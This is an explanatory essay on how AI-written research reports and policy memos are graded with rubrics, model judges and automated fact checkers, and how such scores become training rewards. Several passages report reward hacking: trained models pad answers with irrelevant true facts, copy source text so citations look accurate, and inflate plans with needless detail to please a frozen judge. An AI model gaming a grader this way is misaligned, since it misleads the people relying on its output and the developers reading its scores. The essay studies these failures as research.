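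Perhaps the judges first agreed because they all liked polished reports, and the dimensions drew their attention to other qualities that they assessed less consistently. Or the dimensions may have made some judges stricter than others, which would lower alpha even if every judge still ranked the reports in the same order. The improvement in validity at this stage is also uncertain, because the correlation with experts barely changed.

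Expert guidance improved all three measures. It consists of concrete statements a judge can look for in the report, so it works partly as an answer key. Han and colleagues' experts were well placed to write one because they had adapted the tasks from exam questions with known answers. An expert could write similar guidance for the congestion memo's account of New York's results, but not for its recommendation.

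With guidance, the judges agreed with the experts on how to rank 84% of pairs, compared with 79% agreement among the experts. But the judges' correlation with the experts was lower than the experts' correlation with each other (0.73 against 0.81), so it would be premature to call the judges as good as a second expert.

### What scientists could specify in advance

Another way to test a rubric's content is to have experts list the faults in finished work and check whether the rubric covers them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. A model drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists edited the drafts before reading any AI-written papers.

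AI agents then did the research and wrote it up. For each problem, the original paper's author read three of the AI papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the comments into separate criticisms and checked them against the rubric and a model judge's verdicts.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict from the judge |
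|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 78% |
| Does it approach your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 48% |

These figures pool all the criticisms. If each paper counts equally, the rubrics covered 97% of major weaknesses and 89% of the criticisms about quality and impact. The pooled figures are lower because the rubrics did worst on the papers with the most criticisms from scientists.

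The coverage of major weaknesses is impressive, but the same scientists wrote both the conditions and the criticisms. Another specialist might have noticed faults they missed. The papers were also weak. None of the 135 papers in the wider study met all of its conditions, so the results don't show whether the rubrics could be used to recognise an excellent paper. The figures for quality and impact are also imprecise. The margin of error on the 75% runs from 52% to 100%.

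Most of the criticisms that rubric grading missed or misjudged required subjective judgement. One scientist complained that the papers didn't tell a story. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how that research motivated the new method. The rubric had two items about this, and the judge rated the paper highly on both because it compared its method with several others. The scientist thought those comparisons didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

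### Why criteria miss judgement, argument and emphasis

Someone writing a rubric in advance can predict what any competent memo needs, such as a revenue forecast, but not what a particular memo will argue or where its argument will go wrong. The criteria therefore tend to be necessary conditions for a good memo. A memo can include a forecast, a stated range and a section on low-income drivers and still be bad.

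The quality of an argument also depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose the memo reports that traffic fell after another city introduced a charge, and concludes that the charge caused the drop. A grader with a checklist can confirm that the memo gives the figure and discusses other explanations. But the grader can't judge whether that discussion is adequate without knowing what else happened in that city, such as a new rail line or a rise in unemployment.

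A rubric could include the criterion "the causal argument is convincing", but applying it requires the overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) cites educational research in which raters given vague criteria interpreted them differently or relied on general impressions. Specific criteria avoid this problem but cover less of what makes an argument good.

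A total score tends to hide how much emphasis a response gives each point. A memo could spend four pages on traffic counts and one sentence on a lawsuit that might block the charge, and still earn full marks for mentioning both. Rubrics also reward inclusion far more than they penalise faults. Aich and colleagues calculated that a response could fail a criterion their simulated panel considered essential and still keep an average of 95% of its score, if the failed criterion was the one that lowered the score least.

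Two memos that meet every criterion in a rubric get the same score, even if one is much better. Yang and colleagues tested how well rubrics separate work of different quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of legal work in three versions each, using prompts intended to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored the work against expert-written rubrics and also chose the better of two versions.

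The order implied by the lawyers' choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. Much of the 0.91 correlation therefore comes from combining many choices.

The intended order is open to question. One lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. But if the prompts mainly changed features that the rubrics didn't cover, the rubric scores were bound to match that order poorly.

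This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' study, in which people using human-written rubrics reached 92% accuracy. The likely reason is that the two studies compared different kinds of answers. Many of the worse answers in Zhang and colleagues' study broke a requirement of the request, which people can detect with a good criterion. The three legal versions came from the same model and probably met most of the same basic requirements, so the lawyers had to judge how well each one served its purpose.

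### The case for using rubrics anyway

A rubric gives people something to dispute. An analyst who loses points for ignoring low-income drivers can point to the passage on page 6, or argue that the city's discount makes the criterion irrelevant. An analyst who hears only that another memo was better can do neither. The city could publish the rubric before anyone uses it, so that drivers and bus passengers could challenge the weights. This wouldn't settle their disagreement over values, but it would show them how the city had weighed those values.

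Nagl makes a similar argument from German examination law. Examiners must give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, and they may not mark a defensible, consistently argued answer as wrong just because it differs from the model solution. A rubric lets others separately check the standard, how it was applied to each answer, and the final decision. Nagl accepts that comparisons ranked the legal work more accurately than rubrics did, but still recommends rubrics as the default where people need to audit a grade. When a student's grade is at stake, he would allow an AI judge to assist an examiner but not to replace one.

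Rubrics can also make scores more accurate. All four judges in the table from Zhang and colleagues did better with a rubric, even one they had written themselves. Han and colleagues' full method raised agreement with experts on pairs of reports from 68% to 84%. Nagl concludes from a review of legal studies that a task-specific rubric does more than any other design choice to bring model judges closer to human graders. However, the legal studies rarely report how closely the human graders agreed with one another.

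Dhole and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On a test of which argument is better, a judge given human-written criteria was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge given none. But the judge with criteria was a small open model and the other was GPT-5.5, so the difference may have nothing to do with the rubric. The judge with criteria also applied the same general ones, such as coherence, to every argument.

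For the mayor's office, the evidence favours using a human-written rubric to give feedback and reject inadequate memos, then having experts compare the rest.

### What a validity study would need

A rubric can be valid for one purpose and not another, so a study of a policy-analysis rubric should start by stating how people will use the scores. Rejecting inadequate memos requires much less precision than choosing the best of ten good ones. For the congestion memo, the main tests could be:

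| Property | Test | Result that would count against the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Two experts mark the same memos independently, and the judge marks each memo several times | The marks put the memos in different orders |
| Content validity | Economists, officials and residents rate each criterion, then read memos and list their faults | Serious faults that no criterion covers |
| Criterion validity | Other experts choose the better of two memos without seeing the rubric, and researchers check forecasts against outcomes | Scores that predict neither the choices nor the outcomes |
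| Construct validity | Researchers change one feature of a memo at a time | Padding raises the score, or a broken argument leaves it unchanged |

The sample should include excellent memos and many pairs that are close in quality, because a rubric can look valid just by separating good work from terrible work. It should also include equally careful memos for and against the charge. If one side consistently scores higher, the rubric is rewarding the recommendation instead of the analysis behind it. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers this way, using different answers that are each defensible.

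Researchers could check the forecasts without waiting years by giving analysts only the documents available before New York's congestion charge began in January 2025, then comparing their predictions with what happened. A recent AI model would be unsuitable for writing these memos because its training data may include the outcome. The study would also need to cover many other policies, because one accurate forecast could be luck.

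To estimate to within 5 percentage points how often rubric scores match experts' choices, experts would have to compare about 400 independent pairs. If two experts each spent an hour on every pair, they would need 800 hours in total.

If developers plan to train a model on the rubric, the study must also include memos from a model already trained on it. In those memos, a criterion like the one on low-income drivers may no longer separate good work from bad.

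## How is a model trained on such scores?

Developers turn opinions about writing into a reward in two main ways. They train a reward model to predict which of two texts people would prefer, or they have a judge mark each draft against a rubric and add up the points. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-scoring drafts more likely. Models trained on rubrics do better on most tests of research writing, but other models usually grade those tests. The best evidence of real improvement comes from a project in which experts compared a model's research plans from before and after training and preferred the later ones 70% of the time.

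### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose analysts read pairs of congestion memos and say which memo in each pair is better. A reward model gives every memo a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers memo A to memo B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

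Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Training adjusts its internal numbers so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people actually made, by minimising this quantity over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(the memo people preferred beats the other one)

If three-quarters of the analysts prefer memo A, the best-fitting gap between the two memos' scores is about 1.1. Once trained, the reward model can score new memos without anyone reading them.

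The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, so a high score doesn't establish that a memo is good. The formula also assumes that one scale can explain everybody's choices, so it hides disagreements over values, as an average of ratings does.

Preference reward models have practical drawbacks too. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they need many comparisons, give developers little control over which qualities they reward, and can end up rewarding features such as length and formatting. The last two problems arise because a comparison doesn't record the reason for the choice. If the memos analysts prefer also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of the analysts' choices from length alone.

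### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric states the reasons in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up its verdicts as follows:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

The score is Σ w·c / Σ w, where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues phrase criteria about faults positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so a draft earns points for avoiding them.

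Mathematics with a known answer fits the same formula, with a rubric of one criterion that a program marks as met if the answer is correct. Developers can also train one model on both kinds of task. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that combining them worked better than using either alone.

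### How GRPO compares drafts

Most of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. ("Policy" here means the model in training.) DeepSeek-AI used it to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO converts each draft's reward into an advantage, which measures how the draft compares with the others written for the same request. Training makes the words in drafts with positive advantages more likely and those in drafts with negative advantages less likely. A cap limits how much any word's probability can usefully change in one step.

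advantage = (draft's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Here is how four drafts of the congestion memo might score on a 15-point rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimates the costs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Discusses equity | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Describes a comparable city | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
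| Considers alternatives | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids unsupported figures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Points** | **15** | **6** | **11** | **8** | **9** |
| **Reward** | | **0.40** | **0.73** | **0.53** | **0.60** |
| **Advantage** | | **−1.39** | **+1.39** | **−0.28** | **+0.28** |

The average is 8.5 points and the standard deviation is 1.80, so B's advantage is (11 − 8.5) / 1.80, or +1.39. Training therefore favours B, even though it is the only draft that doesn't tell the mayor what to do. The recommendation has the largest weight of any criterion, but the criteria that B meets add up to more. D would overtake B only if the recommendation were worth more than 6 points, and A would do so only if it were worth more than 9.

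One such step won't necessarily ruin the model. Because a recommendation can take a single sentence, one of the later drafts would probably include it and meet every other criterion too, which would earn 15 points and beat B. A sound causal argument is much harder to produce by chance, and this rubric has no criterion for one. If the best-argued memo came last in its group, the reward would not correct that.

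The criterion on unsupported figures has no effect here because it adds two points to every draft. If all four drafts had the same total, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose four memos deserve the same score, but the judge wrongly gives one of them extra credit. That memo's advantage is +1.73 and the others each get −0.58, whether the extra credit was two points or a tenth of a point. The overrated memo's advantage is larger than the one B got for covering much more than its rivals.

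### Rubrics built from reference answers

Training is supposed to raise the reward, so a higher reward is weak evidence of better writing. A result is more convincing when the final assessment uses a different judge and different criteria from those used in training.

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

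One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives the most weight to applying the formula and recommending the safer dose, so it works partly as an answer key, like the expert guidance in Han and colleagues' study.

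In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

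Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones here, but not in Zhang and colleagues' test of rubrics for judging pairs of answers. The reference answers probably explain much of the difference between the two results, since the model-written rubrics did worse without them.

The judge in these runs read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. This worked better overall than the weighted sum in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional didn't lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. A judge may already weigh the criteria reasonably well without labels, or the model that assigned the labels may have done it badly.

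GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so any bias it has toward a certain style could have raised scores in both training and the test. Physicians wrote the test's criteria, which reduces the overlap between training and test grading but doesn't remove it.

Rubric training also beat training on overall ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The relative gain was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, but choosing the right option is a much narrower skill than writing an analysis.

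### Research plans that experts compared

Published papers are another source of rubrics, because they record what solving a research problem turned out to require. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used 6,872 machine learning papers to train a model to write research plans. One AI model extracted research goals and draft rubrics from each paper, and another chose the best goal and cut its rubric to ten items.

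One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, a fully automatic method and a way to decide when to stop editing.

Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, wrote plans from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the model graded them using both the goal and the rubric. This can work because checking a plan against ten stated requirements is easier than writing one that meets them. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also met seven general standards, such as being specific and using money and effort efficiently. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus one point if the plan exceeded 750 words. In early experiments without a limit, plans had grown much longer.

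For the final test, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Quality compared | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
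| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts had no part in the reward, so this is much stronger evidence than a rise in rubric scores. But the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans. The experts also graded the plans against the rubrics, which may have influenced their comparisons.

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they chose the trained model on 31 of them. This is about what the 70% figure alone would produce. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model with a probability of 0.7 on every goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals and chosen the trained model on 34 of those. The experts' choices therefore show that the plans improved on average, but give little sign that the experts agreed on which plans improved, though tied scores may hide some agreement.

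The majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (a kappa of 0.30), so model judges were not a close substitute for the experts. Training also improved plans for medical research and for new papers in other fields, by 12% to 22% in relative terms, but those gains are less certain because the evidence for them comes from the same three models.

Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score plans throughout training. The frozen copy's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude's scores began to lag behind. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

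Even before then, the two judges disagreed about cost and effort. The frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less so. The experts' low rating for feasibility supports Claude's judgment.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't reward useful evidence that nobody expected. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *DR Tulu* by changing the rubrics while training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long, cited answers.

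Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for most questions and wrote criteria that applied throughout training. At every step, it compared the model's latest answers and the material the model had found, then wrote new criteria. Some of these rewarded a strength that only certain answers had, while others penalised a fault, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. If the model had found a useful traffic count while writing one draft of the congestion memo, a new criterion could have rewarded drafts that used it. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

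To keep the list short, a program deletes new criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. This saves money and loses little at that step, because a criterion that every draft meets provides no training signal for GRPO. However, the criteria that vary most aren't always the most important. Ranking by variation alone would put costs and equity, which two of the four memos covered, above the recommendation, which three memos made.

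Shao and colleagues give faults negative weights and divide the total score by the sum of the positive weights alone. Under this formula, Memo B would score 9/13 instead of 11/15, and a blank page would score 0 instead of 2/15. Standard GRPO would produce the same advantages either way, because the change shifts and scales every reward in the group by the same amounts.

After initial training to imitate examples from GPT-5, the model averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks of long answers. Reinforcement learning raised this to 65.6. New criteria contributed up to 2 points over the initial search-based rubrics. In a separate 500-step test, search-based rubrics raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while one general rubric for every question raised it only to 54.8.

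The gains didn't depend on a much stronger judge. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, both wrote the rubrics and marked the answers, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did so.

People had written or checked the benchmarks' criteria, so the benchmarks didn't just reuse the training rubrics. But the benchmarks and the reward both use checklists, so an answer that mentions more of the expected points can do well on both without being better argued. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training didn't always lead to higher benchmark scores.

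Questions with known answers provide a more independent check. An early version's accuracy on short factual questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though reinforcement learning had used only long answers. The training therefore seems to have improved the model's research as well as its ability to satisfy a checklist.

### Scoring each stage of the work

Scoring only the final answer can penalise good work. If a model plans its research well and then writes a bad memo, GRPO makes the good plan less likely too. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide the work into planning, research, review and writing, and have Gemini 3 Flash score each stage against its own rubric. They then calculate a return for each stage:

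return = the stage's own score + a weighted sum of the later stages' scores

GRPO compares these returns separately at each stage. Suppose the first draft's plan scores 0.9 and its final memo 0.4, while the second draft's plan scores 0.5 and its memo 0.6. If half of the memo's score counts towards the plan and we ignore the middle stages, the plans' returns are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Training then favours the first draft's plan and the second draft's memo. With a single score for the finished memo, it would have favoured everything in the second draft.

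Li and colleagues also train the model to write lessons from its completed attempts. A judge rates how useful each lesson would be, and the best ones go into a collection that the model can consult on later attempts during training.

They compared the result with DR Tulu on four benchmarks, using a version of DR Tulu from 1,900 training steps:

| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
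|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
| RubricEM before reinforcement learning | 39.0 | 71.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 49.2 |
| RubricEM after 1,400 steps | 49.3 | 74.5 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 55.5 |

RubricEM finished 1.9 points ahead of DR Tulu, but it was already 3.2 points ahead before reinforcement learning, having trained on examples generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reinforcement learning added 6.3 points to RubricEM and 7.6 to DR Tulu, which trained for longer. The table therefore doesn't show that scoring each stage works better.

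In a second, fairer experiment, Li and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting point for 600 steps each. Scoring by stage and learning from past attempts each beat DR Tulu's method on average, and the combination did best. They trained each version only once and tested it on 100 questions per benchmark, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Other researchers had developed the benchmarks' grading methods and compared them with human judgements. This reduces the risk that Li and colleagues tailored the test to their training, but most of the evidence for better reports still comes from model judges. As with DR Tulu, questions with short answers provide a check. The average score across four such tests rose from 67.8 to 73.5. The largest gain, from 37.0 to 53.0, was on questions that required extensive searching.

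### Training against a critic

Developers can train a second model to look for the fault most likely to matter, instead of listing every possible fault in advance. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second model a critic. When the model being trained, the writer, produces a short biography, the critic picks a statement it predicts is false, and a fact-checking program compares that statement with Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the statement is false, the writer gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. As the writer improves, the critic has to find less obvious mistakes.

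This standard is stricter than a rubric total. The aim is a text that passes every check, so one serious failure outweighs any number of strengths. All four congestion memos would score zero because each fails at least one criterion.

Wu and colleagues trained both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of texts in which one passed the check and the other failed. It makes the passing text more likely relative to the failing one, without a separate reward model.

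They tested the method on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who weren't in the training data. The writer was Qwen3-8B:

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Fact checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Preference reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

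The critic's main advantage was that it needed less than a fifth as many checks as the method that verified every fact, with similar accuracy.

The critic also had to keep learning. In a test with a smaller writer, training with a frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts than training with a learning one (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because the writer included fewer facts. Correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8 with the frozen critic, and rose to 21.6 with the learning one.

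The same fact-checking program settled the critic's objections and measured the final accuracy, so the test would miss any errors the program makes consistently. The programming results are more independent because the standard benchmarks came with their own tests. On those benchmarks, one model's average rose from 55.1 to 56.6 and another's from 50.8 to 53.2.

Wu and colleagues' method reduces the work of checking, but it still needs something that can be checked, such as a revenue figure in the congestion memo.

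### What developers of large systems disclose

Most of these projects trained small models and published their methods in detail, but the developers of commercial systems may reveal less. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a research system from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. The team builds research tasks and rubrics for training, starting from review articles or collections of sources. Every factual criterion needs supporting evidence, and analytical criteria specify which comparisons or inferences that evidence justifies.

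For tasks based on articles, the team can also search for each required fact in other sources and revise or drop criteria it can't support. A model then carries out the tasks, and the team collects the model's plans, searches, drafts and edits as possible training examples.

The team describe the training itself in only three sentences. They say they used this data alongside other data in the middle and later stages of training LongCat's general-purpose models, but they don't give a reward formula or an algorithm. They also cite OpenAI's 2025 safety document for its Deep Research product, which describes reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, including open-ended ones graded with rubrics.

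LongCat's system scored higher than the research products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on three public benchmarks, though its lead on DeepResearch Bench was only 0.3 points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the outputs, so LongCat didn't grade its own system. But the scores don't isolate the effect of the rubric-based data.

Most of the improvement over an earlier system came from a new process in which several agents plan, research and edit. This process raised the previous LongCat model's average from 47.0 to 58.1. Switching to the current model added another 4.1 points, which could have come from the new data or from other changes.

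The team acknowledge that their system, LongCat, prioritises finding evidence and covering requirements, and that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. On their own benchmark, an automatic judge gave LongCat 53.0 for presentation and OpenAI's product 74.6, but the two systems' overall scores were almost equal, at 76.0 and 76.6.

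## Can a fact checker stand in for the missing answer?

Automatic fact checkers split a text into claims, look for evidence on each one and report the share that the evidence supports. They can catch false statements that a judge might overlook in a well-written report. But a text can be entirely true and still fail to answer the question. Models trained to raise this share have learned to pad their answers with irrelevant facts or to copy sentences from their sources. Fact checks therefore work better as a minimum standard than as a measure of quality.

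### How a checker turns a text into a percentage

The usual method comes from two papers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked chatbots' biographies of people against Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extended the method to other kinds of writing. Researchers still use VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) makes it the main measure of accuracy. It has five steps:

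1. **Split.** A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence and writes out each claim so that it makes sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns.
2. **Drop.** The model leaves out anything that evidence can't settle, such as advice, opinions and fiction. FActScore has no such step, because nearly everything in a biography is checkable.
3. **Retrieve.** A program enters each claim into Google and collects up to ten results.
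4. **Decide.** A model marks the claim as supported if the results back every part of it.
5. **Count.** The program calculates factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all extracted claims

If a fact checker extracts 40 claims from a congestion memo and finds 34 of them supported, the memo's precision is 85%. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography and put ChatGPT's precision at 58%. The best automatic checkers came within two percentage points of the human checkers' precision figure for each chatbot. Their individual verdicts were less reliable than that suggests, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

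A text with one true sentence has a precision of 100%, so VeriScore also measures recall. It divides the number of supported claims by K, the typical number of claims in answers to similar questions, and caps the result at 1. The final score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall usually means the share of relevant facts that a text includes. Here it measures only the number of supported claims, whatever they are about.

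### Where errors enter

Splitting a sentence can lose some of its meaning. One of Song and colleagues' examples says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. The review *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) found no rule in the research it covered that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth.

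A fact checker can also split the same response into different claims from one run to the next. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some lists counted nearly the same claim twice, and others included song titles alone as claims.

Ignoring material that can't be checked is reasonable when scoring an encyclopaedia entry but awkward for a policy memo. The memo's most important sentence, "The city should introduce the charge", is advice that can't be fact-checked, so it isn't scored.

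The checker may retrieve nothing useful about a true claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left the rest unsettled. VeriScore labels both the contradicted and the unsettled claims "unsupported", although the results contradicted only 9 of those 144 claims.

The choice of evidence also affects the scores. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies first against web searches and then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about 20 points lower for the models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed.

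Finally, the checker can misread the evidence. Two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence that the search results support a claim, but rejections are wrong often enough that they are mainly a reason to check again.

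### True, supported and relevant

Claim checkers can look for three different things: whether a statement is true, whether its cited source supports it, and whether it helps to answer the question. The congestion memo could pass any two of these tests and fail the other:

| Sentence in the memo | True? | Does the cited source support it? | Does it help the mayor decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Truck traffic on the Cross-Bronx Expressway will rise", citing the official assessment | No, on the MTA's figures | Yes | Yes |
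| "New York's charge raised over $550 million in its first year", citing an article from 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "London introduced its charge in 2003", citing a history of the scheme | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

The citation score in DeepResearch Bench covers only the second test. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks skip claims with no citation and approve claims whose sources are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The presence of a citation is even weaker evidence. In Min and colleagues' study, the search-based chatbot Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

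Even specialists find it hard to judge whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level researchers check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The researchers judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of those claims contained a planted error, so even if the researchers wrongly rejected every sound claim, they missed 24% of the errors.

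The researchers were much more accurate when an AI checker challenged the existing verdict with evidence and they decided which side had the better case. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds. The AI checkers also became stronger with each round, so the improvement can't all be due to the change in the researchers' role.

### Rewarding true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO. Their reward has three parts:

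reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × win

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, "win" is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

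They then trained versions with different parts switched on and tested them on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with the untrained model's.

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
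| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further, because the model included more general facts that had little to do with the question.

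In an early experiment, someone asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward brought the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. No person checked these results. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measure of precision, though different models ran it each time, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of VeriScore.

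An invented example shows why irrelevant facts are rewarded. Suppose the mayor asks whether a $9 charge would pay for 50 new buses. Draft A has ten true sentences about the history of road tolls. Draft B has six, about how many cars enter the centre, how many are exempt, what collection costs and what a bus costs. The checker extracts one claim from each sentence and finds support for all of them.

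| | Draft A: ten true sentences | Draft B: six true and useful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 100% | 100% |
| VeriScore, with K = 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Precision part of the training reward | 10/11 = 0.91 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| With 0.1 added for relevance | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Plain precision doesn't distinguish between the drafts, and both VeriScore and the precision part of the reward score the useless one higher. The relevance reward puts Draft B ahead if the judge prefers only Draft B to the reference answer. The weight of 0.1, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used, gives limited protection, since a draft with 23 true but irrelevant sentences would score 23/24 and narrowly beat Draft B.

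The reward also discourages risk. If Draft B added a revenue forecast that the checker extracted but couldn't confirm, the precision part of its reward would drop from 6/7 (0.86) to 6/8 (0.75), even though the mayor might find the forecast more useful than anything else in the draft.

### Do the published gains hold up?

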